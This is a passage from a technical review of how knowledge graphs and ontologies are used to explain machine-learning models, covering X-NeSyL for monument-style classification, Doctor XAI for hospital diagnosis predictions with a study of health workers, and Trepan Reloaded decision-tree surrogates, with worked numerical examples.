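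*K-Paths* offers less direct support. Keeping only the selected paths shrank the graph by up to 90% without significantly harming the performance of neural networks trained on it. A small set of readable facts may therefore contain most of what such a network needs. But the method depends on known types of interaction and may miss new ones, which is a drawback when looking for an unknown mechanism.

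None of these studies compares a simple rule learner with an embedding model on the same graph, drugs and labels. *Pharmacogenomic Knowledge Graph Augmentation for Graph Neural Network-Based Drug-Drug Interaction Prediction* favors explicit features when a graph's relations vary in quality, but calls a direct comparison with embeddings "an open question". Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much accuracy Bresso and colleagues gave up for rules that a pharmacologist can read.

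## During training: teaching an image classifier an expert's graph

Bresso and colleagues could use small trees and rules because each of their inputs was a named fact. A photograph is made of millions of pixels, and nobody can write a short list of rules about pixels that recognises a church. Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues (2022), in *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology*, kept a neural network to recognise the parts of a building and used a graph from experts to influence what the system concludes from those parts. During training, X-NeSyL compares the system's explanations with the graph and pushes them closer to it. Because this training rewards agreement with experts, more agreement afterwards is weak evidence that the system reasons as they do.

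### The photographs and the graph

The task is to name the architectural style of a monument from a photograph of its facade. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues used 1,092 images from a collection called MonuMAI. According to DaSCI's *MonuMAI-Open Data*, the public release has 1,514 images in four styles: Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance and Baroque. Some came from the internet and others from users of a phone app. The collectors chose sharp pictures in which the monument is centred and fills most of the frame, so a system that does well on them may do worse on holiday photographs.

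Three experts annotated the images with the style of each monument and its key elements. *Greybox XAI* (2022), which describes a later system tested on MonuMAI, reports 15 kinds of element, each marked with a box showing its position in the picture.

The experts' graph links styles to their typical elements, such as horseshoe arches for Hispanic-Muslim buildings, and pointed arches and pinnacles for Gothic ones. With four styles and 15 elements, it can have only 60 such links, compared with the 88 million triples that Bresso and colleagues worked with, so an art historian could check the whole graph in an afternoon.

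A graph like this also guides training with little human effort, because one link applies to every photograph. Most methods that train a model on human explanations need a person to mark the relevant region of each image, and *From Attribution to Action* (2025) notes that this work limits how far they scale. Methods that avoid human marking may rely on regions with no clear meaning. X-NeSyL still required some manual work, because someone had to draw the boxes.

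However, the graph describes what is typical of a style, so a good explanation of one photograph can differ from it. For example, a Gothic church may have no pinnacles, or may have gained a Baroque doorway two centuries later.

### From a photograph to a style

In EXPLANet, the network in X-NeSyL, a detector finds the building elements in the photograph and gives each kind a score. A classifier then predicts the style from those scores. This makes EXPLANet close to a concept bottleneck model, with the building elements as the concepts.

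The next step is to find out which elements drove the classifier's decision. X-NeSyL uses SHAP, a feature attribution method based on an idea from game theory called the Shapley value. SHAP imagines revealing the elements to the classifier one at a time, and records how much the score for a style changes when each element appears. The change can depend on what came before, so SHAP averages over every order:

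attribution of element i = average over all orders of (score after revealing i − score before revealing i)

For a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and if we treat the elements as independent, this simplifies to:

attribution of element i = weight of i × (score of i in this photograph − average score of i)

The attributions form a small graph, in which an element is linked to a style if it counted in that style's favour. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues compare this graph with the experts' graph using a graph edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. A procedure called SHAP-Backprop then uses the differences to guide further training. X-NeSyL therefore changes both the model's structure and its training, so it counts as in-model in either sense of the term.

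### Two styles and three elements

To show how such a penalty works, this small example uses made-up numbers, a linear classifier and a simple penalty in place of SHAP-Backprop's. Suppose the photograph shows a Gothic church with a horseshoe arch left from an older building on the site.

| | Horseshoe arch | Pointed arch | Pinnacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in this photograph | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
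| Average score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Weight for Gothic | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Weight for Hispanic-Muslim | 3 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Attribution for Gothic | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Attribution for Hispanic-Muslim | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Style linked by the experts | Hispanic-Muslim | Gothic | Gothic |

Multiplying the scores by the weights gives 2.5 for Gothic and 1.52 for Hispanic-Muslim, so the classifier is right, but partly for the wrong reasons. If any attribution above 0.1 counts as a link, turning its graph into the experts' graph takes three edits: removing the link from horseshoe arch to Gothic, removing the link from pinnacle to Hispanic-Muslim, and adding a link from pinnacle to Gothic.

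Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, give the general form of what this sort of training minimises:

total error = prediction error + λ × explanation error

The number λ sets how much the explanation error counts toward the total error. In this example, the explanation error is the sum of all positive attributions that have no link in the experts' graph, 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The classifier gives Gothic a probability of 73%, so the usual measure of prediction error, −ln(0.73), is about 0.31. With λ at 0.5, the total error is about 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.66.

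Training could now set the two offending weights to zero. The explanation error disappears and only one edit remains, for the missing pinnacle. But the probability of Gothic drops to 65%, because the horseshoe arch no longer adds to the Gothic score, and the prediction error rises to 0.44. The total still falls, so training would keep the new weights even though the classifier gives the right answer a lower probability. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the horseshoe arch really helps identify Gothic buildings or just happened to appear with them in the training photographs.

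Training can also lower the total by leaving the weights alone and changing the detector. Suppose the detector comes to give the horseshoe arch a score of only 0.2, the average. The arch then has no attribution for either style, and the probability of Gothic rises to 88%. The total falls to 0.23 only because the detector now misses an arch that is really there. The edit distance would stay at three, since the arch would no longer count towards Hispanic-Muslim either, but the mistake lowers the penalty itself. The experts' boxes work against this, because when a detector is trained on them, its loss rises with every element it misses. How well they do so depends on how much weight training gives the boxes relative to the graph.

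### More correct or only more agreeable

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that X-NeSyL improves both performance and explainability, by which they mean the degree to which the machine's explanations align with those of human experts. They present combining expert knowledge with deep learning as a sound basis for explanation. SHAP-Backprop will score well on explainability defined this way if it works at all, because it trains the system towards the quantity that the metric measures.

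There is a reasonable case for their position. If the experts are right about which elements indicate a style, a classifier that uses those elements should cope better with unfamiliar buildings than one that relies on, for example, the colour of the stone. It also gives an art historian reasons for its classifications that she can dispute. Rajabi and Kafaie say X-NeSyL is meant to narrow the gap in knowledge between experts and AI models, though they list it under healthcare, which seems unrelated to recognising Gothic pinnacles.

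If EXPLANet is more accurate than an ordinary image classifier, the experts' boxes could account for the difference, rather than the graph. EXPLANet's detector is trained on these boxes, which mark where the elements are, while an ordinary classifier learns from the style labels alone. A cleaner test of the graph is to train EXPLANet with and without SHAP-Backprop on the same boxes.

Faithful explanations are easier to produce with X-NeSyL than with methods that score individual pixels, because its classifier has only 15 inputs. A computer can try all 32,768 possible sets of elements. Some uncertainty remains because SHAP requires a choice of score for absent elements, and some of the sets it tries would never occur in a real building. But these problems are modest compared with those of attributing a decision to 50,000 pixels.

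The larger gap is in the first step, which is as opaque here as in other concept bottleneck models. The detector might have recognised the horseshoe arch by the patterned tiles that often surround one. The explanation would then match the experts' graph perfectly but mention only the arch, even though the system had relied on the tiles.

Scores can also carry information that their names do not suggest, a problem called leakage. A detector might learn to give pinnacles a score of 0.31 in Baroque photographs and 0.34 in Renaissance ones, and a classifier could pick up the difference. Leakage undermines one of the main attractions of these models, that a user can correct a concept ("that is not a horseshoe arch") and get a better prediction. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes how the two parts of such models can be trained. Training them together gives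 the best task accuracy, while training the classifier on the true concepts gives the most accurate concepts but somewhat lower task accuracy.

CUB, a collection of bird photographs often used to test concept bottleneck models, originally had separate labels for every picture, according to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026). Many researchers use a simplified version that gives all pictures of a species the same labels, chosen by majority vote. A bird whose belly is hidden behind a branch then still has a label for its belly colour, and a network can only get that label right by recognising the species first. MonuMAI's boxes avoid this problem because they mark elements in the individual photograph.

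### Planting shortcuts on purpose

To test whether training on explanations changes how a model decides, researchers need to know what the model should ignore. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore built their own images, placing pictures of clothing on unrelated backgrounds, and trained a network to name the garment. They added shortcuts that predicted the right answer in up to 95% of the training images: a coloured square in the corner, a particular type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. In a second set of test images the shortcuts were random, so a network that relied on them would do badly.

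They compared two ways of using a mask that marks the garment. The first, as in X-NeSyL, adjusts the explanation during training, either by penalising attribution outside the garment or by matching the attributions to the mask. The second changes the training images, for example by adding pictures that show only the garment.

| | Adjusting explanations | Changing the images |
|---|---|---|
| Largest average gain in accuracy with random shortcuts | 1.6 points | 4.8 points |
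| Main benefit | explanations match the mask better, by up to 14 points | the network relies more on the garment |

Adjusting the explanations therefore shifted the attributions towards the garment much more than it shifted the decisions. Neither approach reliably improved faithfulness, which Dembinsky and colleagues tested by altering parts of the image. They also chose the value of λ that gave the highest accuracy on the images with random shortcuts, then reported the gain on those same images. This tends to inflate the gains from both approaches, so even the small gain of 1.6 points may be an overestimate.

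The better approach, cutting out the garment, removes a coloured square or a background. Its gains were weaker and less consistent for a tint, which also covers the garment. A method that discouraged confident answers when the garment was missing rarely helped. On images without planted shortcuts, none of the methods made a noteworthy difference, presumably because there was little to correct.

Earlier work is consistent with this. Dembinsky and colleagues cite Viviano and colleagues, who found that guiding attributions can help when conditions change and hurt when they do not, and that attributions in the right place do not guarantee better performance on unfamiliar data. They also cite Talies and colleagues, who trained a network to find the tips of cracks in materials and based the target explanation on the stress field around the tip instead of hand-drawn masks. Like the experts' graph,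 that target is justified by more than what looks right to an annotator.

These results may not apply to X-NeSyL. Dembinsky and colleagues used no knowledge graph, and their pixel attributions were based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. X-NeSyL's classifier has to work from named elements, which should block some shortcuts. Researchers could easily repeat the experiment with X-NeSyL by putting a coloured square in the corner of most of the Gothic photographs, training classifiers with and without SHAP-Backprop, then testing them with the square moved to photographs of other styles. If the graph changed what the system relies on, accuracy should fall less with SHAP-Backprop than without it.

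### Adding the graph's categories to the labels

In *A Framework for Explainable Deep Neural Models Using External Knowledge Graphs*, Daniels, Frank and colleagues (2020) used a graph during training without penalising any explanation. The task was to recognise types of scene, such as a bedroom or a street. They used 8,446 photographs from the ADE20K collection, which has labels for 1,268 kinds of object, and matched these objects to WordNet, a large dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. A picture labelled "silver bird statue" thereby gained the labels "statue" and "decoration". A neural network learned to predict the objects and the broader categories, and a logistic regression, whose weights serve as the explanation, then predicted the scene from that output.

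The broader categories help because most objects are rare. The training images may include too few silver bird statues for the network to learn to recognise one, but they include many statues.

| Method | Scene accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, trained directly on scenes | 81.7% |
| Predicted objects, original labels | 75.1% |
| Predicted objects, with WordNet categories | 78.8% |
| True objects, with or without WordNet categories | 91.0% |

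The two middle rows use only labels that appear at least 400 times. The graph recovered more than half of the accuracy lost by classifying images through their objects. It added nothing when the regression had the true objects, so here it helped by compensating for poor object recognition, not by adding new information about bedrooms.

Rajabi and Etminani say this system predicts every node of a graph and then passes information between the nodes. Daniels and colleagues use almost the same words to describe an earlier system, which Marino and colleagues introduced in *The More You Know* (2016). According to *Integrating Knowledge and Reasoning in Image Understanding* (2019), that earlier system starts from objects detected with high confidence, spreads information to related nodes, and learns which nodes are important enough to follow next. For instance, detecting a saucer might make a cup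 more likely.

Daniels and colleagues' network has no such step. The closest thing is a correction after the predictions, for cases where the network reports a chair but no furniture. The program looks for new scores that keep this quantity small:

√(sum of (new score − old score)²) + sum of max(child − parent, 0)

The first part keeps the changes small, and the second is above zero whenever a narrow category scores higher than the broader one that contains it. There were only 784 such contradictions among 150,325 predictions, because the network had already learned most of the hierarchy from the labels. Of the 1,547 predictions involved in these contradictions, 730 were correct before the correction and 828 were correct after it. The correction raised scene accuracy from 77.3% to 77.4%.

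To avoid leakage, Daniels and colleagues insist on training the two parts separately, since the object scores could otherwise come to encode something other than the presence of objects. Their explanations are faithful to the second step for the same reason that Bresso and colleagues' rules are, but they can easily be false. Object recognition was mediocre, with an average precision of 0.60, so the system may call a room a bedroom because of a bed that is not there. Adjusting the object scores so that a value above 0.5 more reliably meant "present" improved object recognition slightly but reduced scene accuracy from 78.8% to 77.3%.

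Daniels and colleagues had also hoped that human categories would help the system learn new scenes. With five examples of each of 26 unfamiliar scenes, the system was right 29.7% of the time using the ordinary network's features, 21.7% using objects with WordNet categories, and 20.2% using objects without them. The graph helped a little, but they call the overall result disappointing. They did not test the explanations on people or check them by removing objects from the pictures.

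### Testing the reasons instead of the attributions

Comparing attributions with a graph can miss a change in a model's reasoning or indicate one that did not happen. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that many popular explanation methods are poor guides to a model's behaviour. It instead tests what a model has learned by building new datasets that follow the same rule but look different. One dataset replaces triangles with pentagons made by cutting a vertical slice out of each triangle's middle. A model that learned the intended rule about orientation should still succeed on it. For monuments, researchers could collect drawings of Gothic facades, which keep the pointed arches but omit the stone and the sky.

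*OCCAM* (2026) describes a way to build a graph from the model's behaviour. The program edits concepts in an image, records how the prediction changes, and stores the results as a knowledge graph of images, concepts, classes and evidence. The links between concepts and classes come from many such edits, without experts specifying them in advance. Comparing this kind of graph with the experts' graph would test X-NeSyL more strongly than comparing attributions, because each link would be based on editing the image itself, so the test would also cover the detector. The test would be only as reliable as the editing, since a program that removes an arch may also smear the tiles around it.

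Another approach judges explanations by how useful they are for training. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) trains networks guided by explanations from eight methods, as well as by the true explanations, and scores the explanations by how well the networks perform on out-of-distribution data. This avoids asking people which explanations look plausible. But Dembinsky and colleagues found that better performance on out-of-distribution data did not reliably come with more faithful explanations, so an explanation with a high score may help train a network without accurately describing how any existing model works.

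The X-NeSyL experiments did not address whether people understand a model better after such training. *Editable XAI* (2026) reports a study in which some participants could rewrite a model's explanatory rules while others could only read them. On an income-prediction task, those who edited rules together with the AI understood its behaviour much better, by more than 1.5 standard deviations on both measures. The paper attributes this partly to the fact that writing rules helps people remember them. An art historian who helps draw up the graph might benefit in the same way, but a tourist who only reads "Gothic, because of the pointed arch" would not have done that work.

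## After training: explaining a hospital diagnosis predictor

X-NeSyL works only if researchers can train the network themselves. A hospital that buys a finished predictor usually can't. It can enter a patient's record and read the prediction, so any explanation has to come from trying many records and comparing the results. *Doctor XAI* (Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi, 2020) describes such a method, which resembles LIME but uses a hierarchy of disease codes to decide which records to try. In a later experiment, the method's explanations led health workers to follow a system's advice more closely, but the experiment could not show whether they made better decisions.

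### The records and the network

The predictor, Doctor AI, is a neural network that takes a patient's past hospital visits in order and predicts the diagnoses of the next visit. Panigutti and colleagues trained a copy on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients from a Boston hospital, using the 7,499 patients with at least two visits. These patients averaged 2.65 visits each, with about 13 diagnosis codes per visit. The hospital assigns the codes at the end of a stay and uses them for billing, so the network gets no test results or symptoms.

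The codes come from ICD-9, the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. The digits before the dot give a general condition and those after it make the condition more specific. For example, 276.1 is hyposmolality (blood that is too dilute) and 276.2 is acidosis (too much acid in the body). Every code belongs to a chain of broader categories:

276.1 hyposmolality → 276 fluid, electrolyte and acid-base disorders → 270–279 other metabolic and immunity disorders → 240–279 endocrine, nutritional, metabolic and immunity disorders → disease

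Each arrow means "is a". The hierarchy is therefore a very simple ontology, with no relations such as "causes" or "treats".

The researchers merged the 4,880 codes in the data into 272 groups for the network to predict, and set out to explain the ten groups it ranked as most likely for each patient. These predictions were not very good. The top ten included 35% of the diagnoses that followed, while repeating the patient's most frequent earlier diagnoses found 38%. The network did better than this baseline with 20 or 30 predictions per patient. Panigutti and colleagues say good predictions were not their goal, which is reasonable for a test of an explanation method.

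### Finding similar patients

Doctor XAI begins by looking for real patients who resemble the one whose prediction needs explaining. It first measures how similar two codes are:

similarity = 2 × d(L, R) / (d(a, L) + d(b, L) + 2 × d(L, R))

Here a and b are the codes, L is the lowest category that contains both, R is the top of the hierarchy, and d is the number of steps between two points. The distance between the codes is 1 minus their similarity.

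For hyposmolality and acidosis, L is category 276, which is one step above each code and three steps below the top. The similarity is 6 / (1 + 1 + 6) = 0.75, so the distance is 0.25. Other codes are further away:

| Code compared with 276.1 | Lowest shared category | Similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 276.2, acidosis | 276 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 244.9, underactive thyroid | 240–279 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 0.75 |
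| 530.1, inflamed oesophagus | none below the top | 0 | 1 |

Without the hierarchy, a program would treat any two codes as equally different, so a broken wrist would be as far from a broken hand as from food poisoning.

Doctor XAI measures the distance between two visits by adding up the changes needed to turn one list of codes into the other. Replacing a code adds the distance between the old code and the new one, and inserting or removing a code adds 1. The distance between a visit with only 276.1 and a visit with 276.2 and 530.1 is therefore 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. To compare whole histories, Doctor XAI uses dynamic time warping, which lines up two sequences even if one patient's illness was spread over more visits. It then selects the nearest patients, and selecting ten worked best.

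These distances are only as sensible as the hierarchy. ICD-9 puts diabetes (250) among the endocrine diseases and nerve damage from diabetes (357.2) among diseases of the nervous system, so the formula gives the two a similarity of zero, although a doctor would consider them closely related. A graph that also recorded which diseases cause which could correct this, but it would need a different distance formula.

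### Making artificial patients

Ten records are too few to show how the network behaves around one patient, so Doctor XAI generates more. Panigutti (2022), in *eXplainable AI for trustworthy healthcare applications*, explains that the new records must be close to the patient's but varied enough to receive different predictions. If the network predicted a heart attack for all of them, a decision tree could not learn what makes the prediction change. Doctor XAI alters the records of the ten similar patients because they already differ from one another, whereas LIME alters the record it is explaining and can't guarantee this variety.

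The simplest way to alter a record is to change each code at random. For comparison, Panigutti and colleagues used a version that draws a new value for each code based on how often and how recently the similar patients had it, ignoring all the other codes. But diagnoses depend on each other. If one of the similar patients had a complication of pregnancy and another had an enlarged prostate, this procedure could produce an artificial patient with both. The network would still return a prediction, but its training data contained no such patients, so the prediction would reveal little about how it handles real ones. The decision tree would then be trained to reproduce these predictions too.

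Doctor XAI uses the hierarchy to avoid this. It picks a code from a similar patient's record and removes every code that shares the digits before the dot. In an example from the paper, a patient has four visits and the program picks 276.4, a mixed acid-base disorder:

| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real patient | 276.1, 276.2 | 276.4, 530.1 | 507, 530 | 276.2, 530.19 |
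| Artificial patient | none | 530.1 | 507, 530 | 530.19 |

The record contains seven different codes, so there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to keep or remove them individually. They belong to only three categories, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to keep or remove them by category, and each of these tests the effect of a whole condition. Removing codes also can't add another patient's diseases to the record.

The artificial patients are more realistic than random ones, but some are still odd. The one above has no diagnosis for the first hospital visit. Removing the diabetes codes from a record would leave in any code for nerve damage from diabetes, because that code begins with different digits. Grouping codes also means that hyposmolality and acidosis are always removed together, so the tree can separate their effects only if some of the real patients had one without the other.

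### Reading a rule from the tree

The program now runs the network on every artificial patient and records the predictions. A decision tree can't take a sequence of visits as input, so Doctor XAI turns each code's history into one number. The number is the sum of 1/2 if the code appears in the last visit, 1/4 if it appears in the visit before, 1/8 for the one before that, and so on. The real patient in the example had acidosis in the first and fourth visits, which gives 1/16 + 1/2 = 0.5625. Every pattern of visits has its own number, so this method preserves the order of visits but not the time between them. Two visits score the same whether they were a week or five years apart.

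The program fits a decision tree to these numbers and the network's predictions. The explanation is the list of conditions that the original patient meets on the way down the tree. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, in *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, give a rule for a patient whom the network expected to have a heart attack:

| Diagnosis | Patient's number | Condition in the tree | Condition in words |
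|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier angioplasty, which opens a blocked heart artery | 0.75 | above 0.3125 | at least once in the last two visits |
| Narrowed heart arteries | 0.75 | above 0.375 | at least once in the last two visits |
| Nerve damage from diabetes | 0 | at most 0.34375 | not in the last visit |

A cardiologist would probably expect the first two conditions. The third is stranger, because diabetes raises the risk of a heart attack, yet the absence of nerve damage, one of its complications, counts towards the prediction. The network may have learned this pattern, in which case the hospital should know about it, or the tree may have picked it up by chance from a handful of similar patients. Someone could check by adding nerve damage to the patient's last visit and running the network again.

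The wording is also looser than the rule. A patient whose narrowed arteries appear only in the second-to-last visit fits the sentence, but their score of 0.25 does not meet the tree's condition. Panigutti and colleagues loosened the thresholds to make the rules readable, but they measured the fidelity of the trees, not of the sentences doctors would see.

The explanation includes none of the broader categories. The hierarchy helps choose the records used to train the tree, but it gives the reader no background knowledge, whereas the path through CYP2C9 gave the pharmacist some. Doctor XAI still fits the post-model definition of Rajabi and Etminani, who cite it, much better than DETERRENT does, because it leaves the finished network unchanged.

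### Fidelity with and without the hierarchy

Panigutti and colleagues explained predictions for 1,000 patients in three ways. Because each prediction is a set of diagnoses, they measured fidelity with an F1 score that compares the tree's diagnoses with the network's.

| Use of the hierarchy | 10 similar patients | 30 similar patients | 50 similar patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| To find similar patients and alter their records | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
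| Only to find similar patients | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Not at all | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

With ten similar patients, the full method scored 0.12 higher than the version without the hierarchy. Using the hierarchy only to find similar patients slightly lowered the score, so the improvement seems to come from how the program alters the records. With 50 similar patients, the advantage almost disappeared.

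I doubt that the whole 0.12 reflects better explanations, because the methods faced different tests. The researchers tested each tree on artificial patients made the same way as those it would normally learn from. They also fitted trees to the ten real patients alone. When they used the hierarchy to find those ten, these trees scored 0.81 on patients with whole categories removed and 0.70 on randomly altered patients. The training records were the same, so most of that difference must come from the test. Patients with whole categories removed are apparently easier to predict for. That may be partly a merit, if the network behaves more regularly on realistic records, but a comparison on the same set of real patients would be more convincing.

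A second measure, called the hit, is 1 minus the share of diagnosis groups on which the tree and the network differ for the original patient. The full method scored 1.00 and the other two scored 0.98 or 0.99. High scores are easy to get because the network predicts only ten of the 272 groups. A tree that chose ten completely wrong groups would differ from the network on just 20 groups and still score 0.93. A score of 0.98 means about five disagreements. The full method's trees reproduced the original predictions almost exactly, which is a minimum requirement for a local explanation.

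The third measure is the number of conditions in the rule. Rules became longer as the researchers included a larger number of similar patients, because the tree had to imitate the network over a wider range of cases. This problem would be much greater for a surrogate of the whole network.

Panigutti and colleagues later repeated the test on MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database, with 43,697 patients. For 1,000 people with common heart conditions, again using ten similar patients, fidelity was 0.90 with the hierarchy and 0.80 without it. The hit was 1 both with and without it, and this time the length of the rules did not change significantly with the number of similar patients. These results are consistent with the first test, but the researchers again tested the trees on artificial patients.

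Doctor XAI also picks at random which codes to remove, so two runs could produce different rules for the same patient, as can happen with LIME. The 2020 paper leaves measuring this effect to future work. As with any surrogate, high fidelity to the model's predictions does not guarantee that the rules are faithful to how the model makes them.

### How health workers used the advice

Fidelity does not measure whether an explanation helps anyone. In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (2022), Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues tested Doctor XAI's explanations on health workers recruited online. They kept the results of 28 people: 20 nurses, five doctors and three others.

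Each participant saw a patient's diagnosis history and estimated the chance, from 0 to 100%, that the patient would soon have a heart attack. The participant then saw the system's prediction and could revise the estimate. Everyone did this for two similar patients. Only one of the two predictions came with an explanation, which coloured the relevant diagnoses on a chart and summarised the rule in words. The researchers varied the order between participants.

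The main measure was the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

The system always predicted a heart attack, which counted as advice of 100%. A nurse who moved from 40% to 60% would have a weight of 20/60 = 0.33, and one who ignored the system would have a weight of 0. The formula ignores direction, so a nurse who went from 40% down to 20% would also get 0.33, despite moving away from the advice.

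The 2023 paper on the system's redesign reports the same experiment with 41 people. It is probably not an independent replication, because many of the participants' comments are identical in the two papers.

| | First report | Larger report |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 | 41 |
| Doctors | 5 | 11 |
| Nurses | 20 | 26 |
| Median weight, prediction alone | 0 | 0.12 |
| Median weight, with explanation | 0.31 | 0.33 |

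In the first report, at least half of the participants did not change their estimate when they saw only the prediction. The difference between the two conditions was statistically significant in both reports. However, the explanations did not significantly change how confident participants felt, how much they said they trusted the system or whether they intended to use it. Panigutti and colleagues suggest that people may not have noticed that the explanations influenced them.

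The experiment shows that explanations increased reliance on the system. It does not show that they improved decisions, because the researchers used only patients for whom the system had correctly predicted a heart attack. Moving towards the advice was therefore always right, and anything that made the system more persuasive would have appeared to help. An explanation could do harm if it also made nurses more likely to follow false alarms. Panigutti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test incorrect advice and raise the possibility of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

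To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers would have to include wrong predictions, because a useful explanation should lead people to follow correct advice more often and incorrect advice less often. Giving some participants a random list of diagnoses in the same format as the explanation would also help. If the random list raised the weight of advice just as much, people would not have been persuaded by the content of Doctor XAI's rules.

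Many participants were dissatisfied with the explanations that had influenced them, which makes the concern about persuasion more serious. A doctor said that deciding had become "more of a lengthy and arduous process". Another participant objected that the system "just highlights the higher risk codes in the patients' record". Others wanted to know the time between visits, the patient's age and weight, or how often the system was right. Knowing how often it was right would have helped them decide how far to trust it, but Doctor AI gave no measure of its uncertainty.

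Panigutti and colleagues think the explanations may be more suitable for developers who are looking for faults than for health workers. In her thesis, Panigutti uses them similarly to audit a fictional commercial system, combining the explanations for many patients to investigate why a predictor misses heart valve disorders in Asian patients over 65. An auditor looking for mistakes has more time to study a list of codes than a nurse who has to decide about the patient in front of her.

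The team redesigned the screen for health workers so that it first shows a sentence without codes, then shows the relevant diagnoses and full history only on request. Ten team members judged the new version clearer, but the team did not test it on health workers.

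## After training: simplifying a decision tree with an ontology

Each of Doctor XAI's rules covers one patient. An auditor at a bank may instead want to know how a network treats loan applicants in general, which calls for a surrogate of the whole network. A decision tree can serve as that surrogate, but it can be hard to follow. In *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) used an ontology to choose the questions in the tree. People in their study read the resulting trees faster and more accurately. A larger study of the same method a year later found that people answered faster on some tasks, but it found no gain in accuracy.

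### Building a tree by querying a network

The method extends Trepan, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995). *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) calls Trepan the first algorithm to approximate a neural network with a decision tree.

An ordinary tree-learning program has a fixed set of records, and every question divides them further. If each question halves a group of 600 applicants, only about 19 are left after five questions, which is a poor basis for choosing the sixth. Trepan can always make more, because it can invent an applicant and run the network to get a label. It works as follows:

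1. Run the network on the training records and use its outputs as the labels.
2. Find the point in the tree where another question could help most. Its priority is the share of cases that reach it × (1 − the tree's fidelity there).
3. Generate artificial cases that fit all the answers leading to that point, until there are at least 1,000 cases to work with.
4. Choose the question that best separates the network's approvals from its rejections.
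5. Stop when nearly all the cases at each remaining point get the same output, or when the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 questions in the original experiments.

For example, a point with 50% fidelity that 10% of applicants reach has a priority of 0.05, so it comes before a point with 90% fidelity that 40% reach, which has a priority of 0.04. A question can also combine several conditions, such as "at least two of these three".

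On four datasets, the trees gave the same answer as their networks on 86% to 96% of test cases and were more accurate than trees learned directly from the records. For heart disease, Trepan's tree was right 82% of the time, compared with 71% for a directly learned tree and 85% for the network.

Trepan draws the value of each feature separately, so an artificial applicant might have no income and an enormous loan. Doctor XAI avoids this problem by removing whole disease categories. Craven and Shavlik at least measured fidelity on real test records, so a tree that had learned mainly from odd cases would have scored badly.

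### Preferring general concepts

To compare questions, Trepan uses a measure based on information gain, which is the amount by which a question reduces uncertainty about the network's output:

gain = H(before) − average H(after), where H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of cases with each output, and larger groups have more weight in the average. H is 1 when the network approves half of the applicants and 0 when it approves all or none of them.

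Trepan Reloaded, the 2021 version, reduces the gain for features that are specific. It measures how specific a feature X is by its information content (IC), which depends on how many concepts the ontology places under it:

IC(X) = 1 − log(number of concepts under X) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

new gain = (1 − IC(X)) × gain

The count under X includes X itself and an empty concept that logicians place below every other concept. In the paper's small loan ontology of 13 concepts, "entity" has a count of 12 and "loan applicant" has a count of 2, so their information contents are about 0.03 and 0.73.

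A made-up example shows how this can change a split. Suppose the ontology has 16 concepts, including "male" and "female" under "gender" but nothing under "marital status". The network approves 100 of 200 applicants.

| | Marital status | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in one group | 75 of 100 married | 70 of 100 men |
| Approved in the other | 25 of 100 unmarried | 30 of 100 women |
| Gain | 0.189 | 0.119 |
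| Concepts counted | 2 | 4 |
| Information content | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| New gain | 0.047 | 0.059 |

Trepan would split on marital status, which separates the approvals better, while Trepan Reloaded splits on gender. But if the ontology's author had also listed "married" and "unmarried" under "marital status", the two features would have equal weights and Trepan Reloaded would also choose marital status. The choice can therefore depend on how thoroughly somebody filled in the ontology, even when the network and the applicants stay the same.

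Trepan Reloaded uses the ontology only to choose among the existing features, without changing their wording. In the heart-attack example of Confalonieri and Guizzardi, a program instead replaced medical findings with a broader term.

Confalonieri and colleagues expected users to be more familiar with general concepts, and cited a 1976 study of categories by Eleanor Rosch and colleagues. That study is best known for a slightly different result, that people find a middle level of generality easiest. For example, they call an object a "chair" more readily than "furniture" or a "kitchen chair". It is also unclear why "gender" should be easier to understand than "married".

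Features missing from the ontology are penalized more heavily, with their gain set to zero. The loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education, so the tree could not split on either. Most people would expect credit history to matter to a lender, but if the network relied on it, this tree could not show that.

This makes the trees risky for finding discrimination, one of the uses that Confalonieri and colleagues propose. Their small tree for loan applications splits on gender early, which they attribute to gender being a more abstract concept in the ontology than being married or self-employed. An auditor could easily take the early split as a sign of how much the network relies on gender. A safer check would be to change only the gender on a set of applications and run the network again.

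### Fidelity and size

Confalonieri and colleagues trained one network on loan applications and another on the Cleveland heart disease data, which covers 303 patients. They wrote an ontology of just under 30 classes for each. They then extracted small, medium and large trees, with up to 10, 20 and 30 questions, with and without the ontology.

| | Loans, without ontology | Loans, with ontology | Heart, without ontology | Heart, with ontology |
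|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the network | 92.8% | 92.6% | 89.2% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy | 82.4% | 80.9% | 86.0% | 82.8% |
| Complexity score | 2.89 | 2.63 | 3.56 | 3.46 |

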